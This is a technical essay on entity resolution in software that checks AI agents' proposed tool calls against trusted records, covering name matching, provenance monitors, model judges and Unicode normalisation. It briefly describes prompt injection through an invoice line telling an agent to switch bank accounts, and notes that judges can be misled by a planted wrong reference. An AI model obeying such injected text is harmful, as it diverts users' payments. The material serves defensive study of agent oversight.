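# Entity resolution in checks of AI agents' actions against trusted records

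## What a record check does, and why sameness is hard to decide

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same real-world person, firm or object. Statisticians call it record linkage, and database engineers often call it deduplication or fuzzy matching. Hospitals use it to join patient files, and investigators use it to look for fraud. A newer use is checking the actions of AI agents, which companies let pay bills, edit customer files and send email. Software that supervises an agent can compare what the agent is about to do with data the company already trusts, but the comparison only works if the software can tell when two differently written names refer to the same thing.

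The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them with some independence, using tools when a goal requires them. Users often state those goals in ordinary language, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and developers give the agent tools such as a web browser or a memory. A tool is a function in an outside program that the model can invoke. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to such programs, each tool has a name and a schema that lists the tool's arguments and their types. To use a tool, the agent issues a tool call, which is a short structured message with the tool's name and a value for each argument. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a call to a weather tool with "New York" as the location.

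In this example, an agent works in the accounts department of a German manufacturer. An employee forwards an invoice and writes "pay Müller GmbH" (GmbH is the German form of a limited company). The agent proposes a call to a payment tool with two arguments, the payee "Müller GmbH" and the amount 4,800 euros, which are the proposed values. The call meets the schema's requirements because the payee is text and the amount is a number, but a misspelt or invented firm name would meet them too. The program behind a tool may also validate values, for example by refusing a departure date in the past, but that requires only the value and today's date.

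A record check goes further by comparing the proposed values with a trusted record, a data source the check treats as correct, before the action takes effect. Here the trusted record is the vendor file, the company's list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts. In *Agenra* (2026), for example, a language for writing rules about what agents may do, the agent proposes tool calls, and a reference monitor, a program that every relevant call must pass through, examines each one before it runs. In the Müller case, the monitor would take the payee from the call and search for it in the vendor file. If it found the firm, the payment would go to the account in that entry. Otherwise, it would block the payment or ask a person.

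The vendor file has no entry for "Müller GmbH", but it has "Mueller GmbH", "Müller Holding GmbH" and "Muller Ltd". Suppose Mueller GmbH is the supplier, entered with ue for ü, as German convention allows. Müller Holding GmbH is the supplier's parent company, a separate legal person with its own bank account, and Muller Ltd is an unrelated British firm. An employee who knows the suppliers would sort this out in seconds, but the software has only the three names to compare, and none is an exact match.

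The check can go wrong in two ways. A false match treats two different entities as the same. If the check accepts Müller Holding GmbH, 4,800 euros go to a company with no claim to them. A false non-match treats two descriptions of one entity as different. If the check rejects Mueller GmbH, a correct payment stops and the supplier waits until somebody looks into it.

Experienced people make false matches too. In January 2009 the High Court in London ordered the winding-up of Taylor & Son Ltd, based in Manchester. The order reached Companies House, the British company register, without a company number. An examiner with about 33 years in the job searched the register by name, found at least two very similar names, and recorded the liquidation against Taylor & Sons Ltd, an unrelated steel fabricator in South Wales. According to the trial judge, Edis (2015), in *Sebry v Companies House*, Companies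 House removed the entry after the company's solicitor telephoned on the next working day. Two directors testified that suppliers still stopped giving credit because of the error and that the bank would not lend any more. The company went into administration seven weeks after the mistake. IMechE's *Liquidated firm wins damages* reports that the court ruled for Taylor & Sons' former managing director.

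The examiner believed that 40 to 60 per cent of such documents arrived without a number, and nobody who gave evidence knew of an earlier mix-up of this kind at the register. The staff had matched names successfully for years, but one mistake still did serious harm. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but that person then has to solve the same matching problem, which the examiner at Companies House was solving about once every two minutes.

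Even exactly equal names don't settle the matter. British law gives each company a unique name as well as a unique number. German law is more permissive: IHK Frankfurt's *Company name law*, a guide from the local chamber of commerce, explains that an identical name in another town is no obstacle to registration. There may be a Müller GmbH in Berlin and another in Munich, and both may send invoices. (Within one town the courts are strict. In 2024 the Berlin Court of Appeal refused to let "Pex Logistik GmbH" onto the register beside "Pax Logistics GmbH", as the law firm FGvW explains in *Company names*.)

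A fixed test that compares only names must give the same answer every time it is given the same pair. But two records with the name "Müller GmbH" sometimes refer to the same company and sometimes to different ones, so such a test can't always be right. It needs other information, such as a town, a register number or a bank account.

Conversely, very different names can refer to the same thing. *A Theoretical Analysis of First Heuristics of Crowdsourced Entity Resolution* (2017) gives the example of "Disney World" and "Walt Disney Theme Park, Orlando", which are the same place. "Disneyland" is a different place, although its name looks much more like "Disney World" than the Orlando name does. People get this right because they know something about theme parks.

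### Three ways to compare two names

A check that compares names has to use some relation between strings as a stand-in for sameness. The strictest is identity: the strings agree character for character. (Even this is less simple than it sounds, since Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, has two ways to encode ü.)

Under a looser relation, two values match if their canonical forms are identical. The software produces these forms by rewriting both values according to the same rules, a step called normalisation. If the rules are to use lower case and write ü as ue, "Müller GmbH" and "Mueller GmbH" both become "mueller gmbh".

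The loosest relation is similarity above a threshold. The software scores each pair and accepts it if the score is high enough. *A Framework for Combining Entity Resolution and Query Answering in Knowledge Bases* (2023) includes a sample rule that two names with a Jaccard similarity above 0.6 belong to the same individual. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of elements they share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. If the elements are words, "Müller GmbH" and "Müller Holding GmbH" share two words out of three and score 0.67.

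With "Müller GmbH" as the proposed payee, the vendor file comes out like this:

| Entry in the vendor file | Really the payee? | Identical string? | Equal canonical form? | Word overlap above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller GmbH | yes | no | yes | no (0.33) |
| Müller Holding GmbH | no | no | no | yes (0.67) |
| Muller Ltd | no | no | no | no (0) |

String identity produces a false non-match. Word overlap does worse, rejecting the supplier and accepting the parent company, partly because of how it measures similarity. If the software counts how many single characters it must change, insert or delete to turn one name into the other, the supplier is the closest match, at two edits, compared with five for Muller Ltd and eight for Müller Holding GmbH. But a check that allows two edits would also accept Taylor & Sons for Taylor & Son, which takes only one. The canonical form gets every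 case right here because somebody chose the rule with German names in mind. A rule that only dropped the dots would turn "Müller" into "muller", leave "mueller" unchanged, and miss the supplier.

The relations also differ in a more basic property, transitivity. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between *a* and *b* and between *b* and *c*, it also holds between *a* and *c*. Real sameness is transitive. If the firm on the invoice is the firm in the vendor file, and the firm in the vendor file is the one in the commercial register, then the firm on the invoice is the one in the register. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) adds that if *a* and *b* are the same entity, and *b* and *c* are not, then *a* and *c* are not the same either. String identity is also transitive, and so is equality of canonical forms, because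 it is identity applied to the rewritten strings: if *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*) and *f*(*b*) = *f*(*c*), then *f*(*a*) = *f*(*c*).

Similarity above a threshold is not transitive. Take the 0.6 rule on words and a chain of three names:

- "Müller GmbH" and "Müller Holding GmbH" share two words of three. The score is 0.67, and the rule accepts the pair.
- "Müller Holding GmbH" and "Müller Holding Berlin GmbH" share three words of four. The score is 0.75, and the rule accepts the pair.
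- "Müller GmbH" and "Müller Holding Berlin GmbH" share two words of four. The score is 0.50, and the rule rejects the pair.

At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, because if two names each refer to the same firm as a third, they refer to the same firm as each other. The outcome also depends on which name the vendor file happens to hold. If it holds the middle name, invoices under either of the other two will pass, but if it holds only "Müller GmbH", an invoice from "Müller Holding Berlin GmbH" will not.

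One way to restore consistency is to merge all records connected by a chain of accepted pairs. *ERBlox* (2016), which combines matching rules with machine learning, does this. When its classifier links *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, the system merges all three, even if *a* and *c* are not similar. The paper acknowledges that this is unsuitable for some applications, and a payment check is surely among them. If the software saved every accepted name as a new alias for the supplier, small differences between names could add up until the check accepted an unrelated payee as the supplier.

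A transitive check can still be inaccurate. Müller GmbH in Berlin and Müller GmbH in Munich have identical names, so a check that relies on string identity will always treat them as the same company.

### Existence, denotation and authorisation

Three questions about a proposed value are easy to confuse: whether it exists in the trusted record, whether it refers to the entity the user meant, and whether the agent is allowed to take this action on that entity.

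Existence is the easiest to test, since it only takes a lookup. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence for AI agents, keeps a list of combinations of tool, argument and value from earlier harmless runs, and looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in it. But if the agent misreads the invoice and proposes "Müller Holding GmbH", which is in the vendor file, a lookup in that file succeeds and the money goes to the parent company.

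Denotation concerns the link between the value and what the user had in mind. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) scores tool choice and entity choice separately, because agents sometimes pick the right tool but the wrong target, such as when they email the wrong Alex. Entity resolution only partly helps with denotation. It can establish that "Müller GmbH" on the invoice and "Mueller GmbH" in the vendor file are one firm, but not that the employee forwarded the right invoice.

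Authorisation is separate from identification. Model Context Protocol describes a handle, an identifier that lets later calls refer to the same object, as "a name, not a capability". It recommends that a server with authenticated users check the caller's rights on every call. The agent may identify Müller GmbH correctly and still lack permission to pay it 4,800 euros without a second signature. Permission to pay any vendor on file up to 10,000 euros would also cover a payment to the wrong vendor. *Agenra* deals mainly with authorisation. It aims to block calls that break the installed policy, even when the agent proposes them deliberately, but it relies on the application to supply correct rules for trusted lookups.

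A check can therefore look thorough without testing whether a name refers to the right entity. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, lists what a guardrail can verify before a high-impact call: that the tool is authorised, user intent is present, the arguments are well formed, sensitive fields come from trusted sources, and the action breaks no policy. The payment to Müller Holding GmbH could pass every item, depending on how one reads "user intent".

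### The bottleneck claim

Some people in the industry think matching is the main obstacle. TechRadar's *The next big thing in AI is agents* calls identity resolution, another name for the same task, the "most essential—and most overlooked" piece of making agents work. Senzing's *What is agentic entity resolution* says that without reliable answers about identity, "no AI system can be truly trusted". Senzing sells entity-resolution software, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

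The claim is too vague to test as stated. A reasonable version for record checks is that when a check lets a wrong action through or blocks a right one, the cause is usually that the software misjudged whether two representations refer to the same thing. If so, better matching should remove most of the errors.

A failure may have causes other than a matching error. The trusted record may be wrong or out of date. The agent may have settled on the wrong entity before the check ran, in which case the names agree and the check finds no discrepancy. The agent may have had no right to take the action. Or a unique identifier may have been available, and nobody used it. The Taylor & Sons case fits both kinds of explanation. The examiner overlooked an "s", which is clearly a matching error. But Edis also blamed management, because a written policy required examiners to reject any order without a company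 number, and nobody had enforced it. With the number on the order, the examiner would not have needed to search by name.

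## How current agent checks compare values

Several agent checks that researchers published in 2026 compare a proposed value with text the agent has already seen, such as the user's request or the output of an earlier tool call, to find out where the value came from (its provenance). For the payment to Müller GmbH, such a check would trace the payee's name to its source instead of searching for it in the vendor file. Provenance matters because of prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. If an invoice contains the line "our bank details have changed, use this account instead", the agent may obey. A check that traces the account number to the invoice rather than the user can stop the payment.

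These checks still face a version of the matching problem because they have to decide whether to treat two strings as a match. Suppose the agent searches the vendor file with a lookup tool before it proposes the payment. The tool returns all three entries: Mueller GmbH (the supplier), Müller Holding GmbH (its parent company) and Muller Ltd. The agent then either copies the payee's name from the employee's message or uses one of the entries.

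### Tracing a value to its source

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor that checks each argument of a tool call separately. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page may supply the text of the email but not the address. PACT therefore gives each argument a role. Recipients and accounts are "targets", which must come from a source at least as trustworthy as the user's own words. Results from internal tools rank below the user, and web pages, emails and retrieved files rank lowest.

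To apply this rule, PACT has to work out where the payee's name came from. Its resolver goes through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user entered, or a constant from the trusted software around the agent, it gets that source's label.
2. If it exactly matches a field or an object identifier in an earlier tool output, it gets the label of that output.
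3. If it is a "high-confidence transformation" of known sources, it gets their combined label, with the lowest trust level among them.
4. If its source is unclear and the argument determines where the agent's authority goes, as a payee does, it gets a low-trust label.
5. In all other cases a language model classifies the source, and the value gets a cautious label if the model is unsure.

If the agent copies "Müller GmbH" from the employee's message, the name matches at the resolver's first step and passes. The match shows that the employee wrote the name, but it doesn't identify the firm, and the payment program still has to find an account. If the agent proposes "Mueller GmbH" instead, the resolver finds that name in the output of the vendor-file lookup and stops before the step that might have recognised it as a respelling of the employee's own words. PACT then blocks the correct supplier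 because tool outputs rank below the user. It blocks Müller Holding GmbH for the same reason.

PACT allows a higher trust level for a tool with an explicit attestation, so a developer could vouch for the vendor file. The names of the supplier and its parent company would then both pass. Whatever the file's trust level, the two names get the same result because both come from that file.

The transformation step would matter if the agent wrote "Mueller" without first checking the vendor file. The published algorithm doesn't define which transformations count. If they don't include changing ü to ue, the payee gets the low-trust label and PACT blocks the payment without sending the case to the language model, which might have applied the German spelling rule.

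*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a check that is less strict about spelling. A language model looks for evidence for every value that the agent should have taken from the context, but the evidence need not contain the value itself. For example, an amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. A model that accepts this would probably accept "Mueller GmbH" if the context contains "Müller GmbH". It might also accept "Müller Holding GmbH", which appears verbatim in the lookup output.

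A further stage of ProvenanceGuard could catch this. A model reads the request and the history without seeing the proposed action, and decides whether more than one action would fit. If so, the software blocks the call. With three similar names in the vendor file, the model may well find several possible payments. Blocking the call would keep the money from going to the parent company, but it would also delay the correct payment until the employee answered a question.

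The stage seems useful when requests are vague. She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 language models on a part of Agent-SafetyBench in which the agent lacks necessary information. Of 148 runs in which the agent did something the user hadn't clearly asked for, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1 per cent on average, while a judge with a single prompt missed 44.3 per cent. On 62 faulty runs from WorkBench, which doesn't concentrate on vague requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7 per cent and the judge missed 32.4 per cent. ProvenanceGuard also intervened in 14.5 per cent of the correct Agent-SafetyBench runs, against 10.9 per cent for the judge, but there were only 34 such runs, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

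At the strict end is a rule by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a language for writing rules about the steps an agent takes. It requires that every entity in the agent's final answer appeared in the output of some tool:

∀*e* ∈ ent(*a*): *e* ∈ out(*τ*)

Here *a* is the answer and *τ* is the record of the run. The function ent uses regular expressions (text patterns) to extract identifiers, file paths and numbers from the answer, and out collects the entities in the tool outputs. The comparison only tests whether an entity from the answer is in the set of entities from the tool outputs. The final answer comes after the payment, so the rule as it stands would not stop a payment. Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on questions about Python code, so company names would need a new pattern.

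If a developer applied the rule to the payee, it would accept "Mueller GmbH" and "Müller Holding GmbH", because both appear in the lookup output. It would reject "Müller GmbH", the name the employee used, unless the agent had also read the invoice through a tool. AgentLTL has separate rules for tool arguments, but in the benchmark these compare each argument with the value in a reference run, which a company doesn't have for a new invoice.

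### Looking a value up in a list

The list of values from harmless runs in *Agent-Sentry* comes closer to a trusted record, although nobody has approved the suppliers on it. It covers 16 kinds of argument. *Agent-Sentry* checks an action against the list only if a classifier can't decide from the order of the tool calls and the provenance of their arguments. The action goes ahead if its combination of tool, argument and value is on the list and the value comes from a trusted source that really contains it. A new value goes to a language model instead of being blocked immediately. The model reads the user's request and excerpts from any untrusted sources.

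Suppose the agent has paid both Mueller GmbH and Müller Holding GmbH before. "Müller GmbH" is then not on the list, so the model decides, and it will probably approve a payment that the employee requested by name. The unfamiliar spelling adds about a second of computing time. Müller Holding GmbH still passes the check, because its name is on the list and comes from the company's own vendor file.

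*Agent-Sentry* catches some wrong recipients even though they are on its list. In one of its test environments, lily.white@gmail.com is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's in others. A list alone would either include the address and allow the attack, or exclude it and break the legitimate tasks. In the attack, the address comes from an untrusted source, so *Agent-Sentry* sends the action to the model, which finds that the user never asked for an email to Lily. This works when the wrong value comes from a suspicious source, but the source doesn't reveal the error when an agent picks the wrong line from a trusted vendor file.

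The paper leaves ambiguous requests out of scope, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. It also acknowledges that the model can't reliably spot a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number in it.

On two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the system blocked 94.3 per cent of successful injections and allowed 95.1 per cent of harmless runs, but the researchers had built its rules and list from those same runs. On runs they had not used, it blocked 93.2 per cent of successful injections and allowed 87.1 per cent of harmless runs. They also tested it with a machine-learning classifier on a larger benchmark of their own, where it blocked 96.8 per cent and allowed 96.4 per cent on runs not used to train the classifier.

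The list contributed little to that last result, settling only 0.8 per cent of the decisions, while the classifier settled 96.1 per cent and the language model 3.1 per cent. With the rule-based classifier, the list settled 15 per cent. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how well looking values up works. They also measure attacks, so they don't cover honest mix-ups between two suppliers.

With the lookup output in the agent's history, the checks treat the three possible payees like this:

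| Check | "Müller GmbH", as the employee wrote it | "Mueller GmbH", the supplier's entry | "Müller Holding GmbH", the parent's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT, normal trust in tool outputs | pass | block | block |
| PACT, developer vouches for the vendor file | pass | pass | pass |
| ProvenanceGuard | up to the model | up to the model | up to the model |
| AgentLTL's rule, applied to the payee | block | pass | pass |
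| List in *Agent-Sentry*, both firms paid before | up to the model | pass | pass |

Wherever a fixed rule makes the decision, the correct supplier and the wrong company get the same verdict.

### Why judges reject correct values

Two of these designs leave the hard cases to a language model, so it matters how such models go wrong. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied models that act as judges of tool arguments. A judge reads part of the agent's history and one proposed value, and returns a score for how likely the value is to be correct. The researchers suspected that the score depends on how the value got into the call, and they distinguished five ways, which they call derivation paths:

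- **Visible:** the value appears in the part of the dialogue that the judge can see.
- **History-only:** the value appears in the full history, but the software cut that passage from the judge's input.
- **Format:** the value matches something in the request or the history after one change of format.
- **Default:** the value is the default in the tool's schema, or a "don't care" value that the schema names.
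- **No-source:** none of these rules finds a match.

Each value takes the first path that fits. For the visible and history-only paths, the software searches for the exact text, including capitals, with some protection against accidental matches (the number 10 does not match 2010 or 10.5). For the format path, it can either put both values in lower case and collapse the spaces, or compare them as calendar dates, numbers or true-or-false values. "MÜLLER GMBH" would therefore match "Müller GmbH", and "5 October 2026" would match "2026-10-05".

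"Mueller GmbH" would not match "Müller GmbH", because no rule turns ue into ü. If the agent had not seen "Mueller GmbH" anywhere, the check would put it on the no-source path, along with values the agent had inferred or made up. The format path covers only the simplest differences in how people write the same value.

Ma and colleagues used three benchmarks, each with a correct reference value, the gold value, for every argument:

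- **FC-RewardBench** supplied 630 single requests, each with a correct call and a wrong call from a real model.
- **ComplexFuncBench** supplied tasks with several steps and long tool outputs, with 347 correct calls and 644 wrong ones, again from real models.
- **FinTrace** supplied 2,334 correct calls for financial queries. The researchers made an equal number of wrong ones by changing a stock ticker, a date or a reporting period.

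Two of the seven judges, CLM and Jev, were scoring models that return only a probability. The other five were language models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. None of the seven was a frontier model. Their input included only the last few steps of the history, with each tool output cut to 1,000 characters. Developers trim histories in a similar way to save space. For example, a trimmer in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents cuts older tool outputs above 500 characters.

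Some judges give higher scores than others across the board, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each judge on each benchmark, at which it accepted 80 per cent of all correct values. They then defined the derivation gap of a path *p* as

Gap(*p*) = *A*(visible) − *A*(*p*),

where *A*(*p*) is the share of correct values on that path that the judge accepts. For the main path of each benchmark the gaps were large, in percentage points:

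| Path and benchmark | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Default, FC-RewardBench | 14.4 (Qwen3-8B) | 50.5 (Mistral-7B) |
| History-only, ComplexFuncBench | 56.0 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 80.5 (Mistral-7B) |
| No-source, FinTrace | 23.3 (Qwen3-4B) | 32.5 (Mistral-7B) |

A judge might reasonably distrust a path on which most values are wrong. That could explain part of the FinTrace gap, since only 45 per cent of FinTrace's no-source values are correct, compared with 97.5 per cent of its visible ones. It doesn't explain the other two rows, where the rates are similar. On FC-RewardBench, 77 per cent of default values and 75 per cent of visible ones are correct. On ComplexFuncBench, 83 per cent of history-only values and 82 per cent of visible ones are correct.

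The obvious explanation for the history-only gap is that the judge can't see the source, in which case one would expect it to be uncertain. To test this, the researchers took 257 requests and moved one value from each into the output of an invented earlier call. This output listed eight entries, only one of them correct, and the request described the correct one by some attribute. In one version, the correct entry came second, where the judge could see it. In the other, it came last, beyond the 1,000-character cut, while a wrong entry stayed in view.

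The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The four judges in this test scored between 92 and almost 100 per cent when they could see the source, and between 40 and 49 when it was hidden. When the correct values they couldn't see were compared only with the wrong entry they could see, the judges scored between 27 and 40, so they usually scored the wrong value above the correct one. A judge in a payment system might do the same if the lookup returned a long list of vendors that was cut off after the wrong Müller but before the right one.

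Missing information doesn't fully explain why judges reject correct values. On FC-RewardBench, the software cuts nothing and the judge reads a schema that includes the default values, yet judges still reject correct defaults more often than copied values. On 142 such defaults, adding a line that repeated the schema's default changed the acceptance rate by about 6 points at most. Adding a short explanation of why the default applied raised it to between 73 and 88 per cent. These judges seem to need a statement of what the value should be.

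DEREF, the proposed remedy, supplies that statement. A separate model reads the full history and the schema but not the proposed value. For each argument, it writes down the value it infers and the source, or notes that the history doesn't determine the value. The judge then reads this reference along with its usual input. AUROC rose for all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. In the test with hidden sources, it rose to between 98 and almost 100.

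DEREF's weakness is that judges also follow a wrong reference. In one example, the user wants an alarm at 5 p.m. When the researchers changed the reference from 17:00 to 15:00, all four judges rejected 17:00 and accepted 15:00. Such complete reversals were rare (14 of 749 cases), but on the two benchmarks with real wrong calls, the swap lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points. A mistake by the model that writes the reference, or a tool output designed to mislead it, could therefore lead the judges to approve a bad payment. Ma and colleagues recommend that high-stakes calls still go to a person or to a check that doesn't rely on the judge.

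DEREF also reintroduces the matching problem. If the reference names "Mueller GmbH" from the vendor file and the agent proposes "Müller GmbH", the judge has to decide whether the two spellings refer to the same firm. The remedy is still an improvement, because it replaces the vague question of whether a value is right with a comparison of two values.

### How much is left for matching

In these studies, the researchers point to causes of error other than misjudging whether two values refer to the same thing, which suggests that matching is not the main bottleneck. The PACT paper traces the "LLM reasoning bottleneck" in its full title to the difficulty of assigning a role to each argument and inferring where each value came from. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic process got 87.1 per cent of the roles and 77.4 per cent of the sources right. When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct labels,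 PACT made no errors in 17 test scenarios.

With automatic labels on AgentDojo, the defence still stopped every attack on the three strongest models, but the agents completed only 38 to 46 per cent of their tasks, compared with 46 to 60 per cent without it. Role errors differ from matching errors because they concern what an argument does, such as whether one named "query" holds a harmless search term or a command that changes a database, rather than whether two descriptions refer to the same entity.

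Source errors are harder to classify because some of them may also be matching errors. To recognise that a value is a rewritten form of an earlier one, the software has to do something close to entity resolution. Fan and colleagues don't say how many of the wrong source labels come from missed rewritings. They consider the most important failure to be that the system trusts some tool outputs too much, which better string matching wouldn't fix.

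The judge experiments separate the effect of spelling differences from that of missing context more cleanly. On the history-only and default paths, the correct value matches its source character for character, so spelling differences can't explain a rejection. Giving three judges the full history on ComplexFuncBench reduced the history-only gap from 57–75 points to 3–22 points, so most of that gap came from text the judges couldn't previously see.

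Differences in representation can matter only on the two remaining paths, format and no-source. Ma and colleagues give the rules for the format path but not the share of values that take it, though their other figures set upper limits on that share. Of the 1,719 correct values in FC-RewardBench, 793 are visible, 185 are defaults and none are history-only. The other 741, or 43 per cent, take either the format or the no-source path.

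On ComplexFuncBench, a judge accepts 80 per cent of all correct values and can accept at most 100 per cent of the visible ones. A gap as large as Mistral's, 36 points between the visible values and all others together, is therefore possible only if the others make up at most 55 per cent of the total. History-only and no-source values make up 45 per cent, which leaves at most about 10 per cent for the format path alone.

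The same figures also show how judges treat these values. On FC-RewardBench, the gap for the 741 values is the overall gap for values off the visible path with the defaults taken out. For CLM that is

(926 × 8.15 − 185 × 31.93) / 741 ≈ 2.2 points.

The seven judges accept reformatted and inferred values nearly as often as copied ones, with a gap of about −3 to 6 points. On ComplexFuncBench the equivalent gap is at most 16 points, while the history-only gap is between 56 and 81. FinTrace is the exception, with a no-source gap of 23 to 32 points, but many of the values there deserve suspicion. A missing source or reference therefore matters much more for judges' false rejections than a different spelling does.

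This is weaker evidence against the bottleneck claim than it seems, because the benchmarks are poorly suited to finding matching errors. Ma and colleagues use one gold value per argument. If the gold value is "Müller GmbH" and the judge accepts "Mueller GmbH", the score can go down even though the judge was right. The checker behind FC-RewardBench allows a set of answers for each argument, but accepts only those listed in advance.

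Two annotators examined 100 supposedly wrong values from each of the other two benchmarks and found that two in each set could also be correct. Elsewhere in the data, a longitude with fewer digits than the gold value counts as wrong, although it may well refer to the same place.

The opposite error, in which a judge accepts a different entity with a similar name, also rarely comes up. FinTrace takes its wrong tickers from other queries and doesn't choose them for their resemblance to the right one. For one of the controlled tests, the researchers also removed 15 values that were meant to be wrong but were other tickers for the correct company. This was sensible for their purpose, since such values aren't clearly wrong. But a record check has to recognise when two tickers belong to the same company, and a test without such pairs can't measure how often a judge misses the match.

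## Putting values into a standard form before comparing them

Software that normalises values usually applies a series of rules, such as converting letters to lower case and writing ü as ue. Together the rules form a function *f* that turns a string into its canonical form, and two values *a* and *b* match if *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*).

The function *f* should be idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing, so *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). A vendor file may already hold names in standard form, and the check may process them again. If the second pass alters a stored name, the supplier no longer matches its own entry.

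Both sides also need the same version of the rules. Suppose an old import program stored "Müller GmbH" as "muller gmbh", while a newer check converts the same name on an invoice to "mueller gmbh". The two forms will never match. According to the Internet Architecture Board's guide *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, using different comparison algorithms can lead to problems ranging from denial of service to elevation of privilege, where somebody gains rights they shouldn't have. Keeping the original spelling lets the software recompute every canonical form when the rules change.

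Finally, different entities should have different canonical forms. This is the hardest requirement. Adding a rule *g* after the existing rules *f* can remove false non-matches, but it can't remove a false match, because if *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), then *g*(*f*(*a*)) = *g*(*f*(*b*)). It may also create new false matches.

### Code points and the four Unicode forms

Unicode identifies characters by numbers called code points, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. It can represent é as the single code point U+00E9, or as the plain letter e (U+0065) followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. The two forms look the same to a reader, but a program that compares code points treats them as different.

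*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), an annex to version 18.0 of the standard, describes four normalisation forms for removing such differences, based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings represent the same characters and should look and behave the same, like the two versions of é. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers characters that may look different. For example, it equates superscript digits and the full-width digits of East Asian typesetting with ordinary digits, and ligatures (joined letters with a single code point) with the separate letters.

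In the names of the forms, D stands for decomposition, C for composition and K for compatibility:

| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point, U+00E9 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| e and accent, U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| fi ligature, U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
| full-width zero, U+FF10 | U+FF10 | U+FF10 | U+0030 | U+0030 |

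Unicode normalization first splits every character into its parts. It then sorts the accents on each letter, because a letter with one dot above and one below could be stored with them in either order. NFD stops there, while NFC then recombines letters and accents where it can. NFKD and NFKC work the same way, except that they also split up compatibility characters, which they don't put back together.

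Normalising a string a second time in any of the four forms doesn't change it. Since Unicode 4.1, a string has also had the same normalised form in every version that contains all its characters. But joining two normalised strings can produce one that isn't normalised, for instance if the second begins with a combining accent. A program that builds a full name from separate fields should therefore normalise the result.

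NFC is close to harmless. Its main drawback is that it replaces some older forms of East Asian characters with the usual ones (U+FA19 becomes U+795E, for example), so it could merge the names of two Japanese families who insist on different forms. The K forms lose much more. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web*, a guide from the web's main standards body, gives the example of "8½" becoming "81/2". If an invoice amount has a footnote mark, as in "4,800¹", NFKC produces "4,8001", and a program that ignores commas then reads 48,001 euros. Whistler compares the K forms to changing upper case to lower case, which is useful in some contexts but can remove distinctions that matter.

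### Upper and lower case

None of the four forms makes "MÜLLER" equal to "Müller". Software uses case folding for that, which maps the upper-case and lower-case versions of a letter to the same character or characters. The result is usually the same as converting to lower case, but the German ß (U+00DF) is an exception. Case folding turns ß, which is normally capitalized as SS, into ss, while converting to lower case leaves it unchanged.

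A vendor file might hold "Weiß GmbH" while the firm prints its name in capitals as "WEISS GMBH". Converting both to lower case gives "weiß gmbh" and "weiss gmbh", which don't match even though they name the same firm. Case folding also turns "ß" into "ss", so both become "weiss gmbh", but so does the name of an unrelated Weiss GmbH. Neither rule can be right every time, because "WEISS" is the capitalized form of both spellings.

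Turkish has a dotted i (U+0069), whose capital is İ (U+0130), and a dotless ı (U+0131), whose capital is I (U+0049). The city name Diyarbakır contains both, and in capitals it is DİYARBAKIR. Unicode's default case folding turns the capital I into a dotted i but leaves ı unchanged, so the two spellings don't match. Turkish rules would fix this, but they would also turn "SIEMENS" into "sıemens", which no longer matches "Siemens". The Unicode Consortium advises against language-specific rules where text has no language label, and vendor files rarely have one. Treating all four letters as the same would merge Turkish words such as *kır* (countryside) and *kir* (dirt).

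Case rules can also make a combination of steps lose its idempotence. Suppose a check converts names to lower case and then applies NFKC. The name "Acme™" first becomes "acme™", because the trademark sign has no lower-case form. NFKC then replaces the sign with two capital letters, giving "acmeTM". A second pass gives "acmetm", so a name that went through once doesn't match one that went through twice. Canonical normalisation avoids the problem. If

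*Q*(*x*) = NFC(fold(NFD(*x*))),

then *Q*(*Q*(*x*)) = *Q*(*x*) for every string. For the looser kind of comparison, Unicode has a ready-made operation, NFKC_Casefold, that is idempotent too.

### Rejecting characters instead of converting them

Besides converting a strange character or leaving it alone, software can restrict which characters it allows. *PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017), a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines how internet software should prepare and compare strings such as usernames. It distinguishes free-form strings, which may contain almost any character, from identifiers, for which safety matters more than expressiveness. Identifiers consist almost entirely of letters, digits and the ordinary symbols on an English keyboard.

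The rules run in a fixed order: character width, any additional replacements, case, normalisation, text direction, and a test of which characters are allowed. Some combinations of rules can change the string again when reapplied, so software should repeat the rules until the string stops changing. If the string still changes after three extra rounds, the software should reject it.

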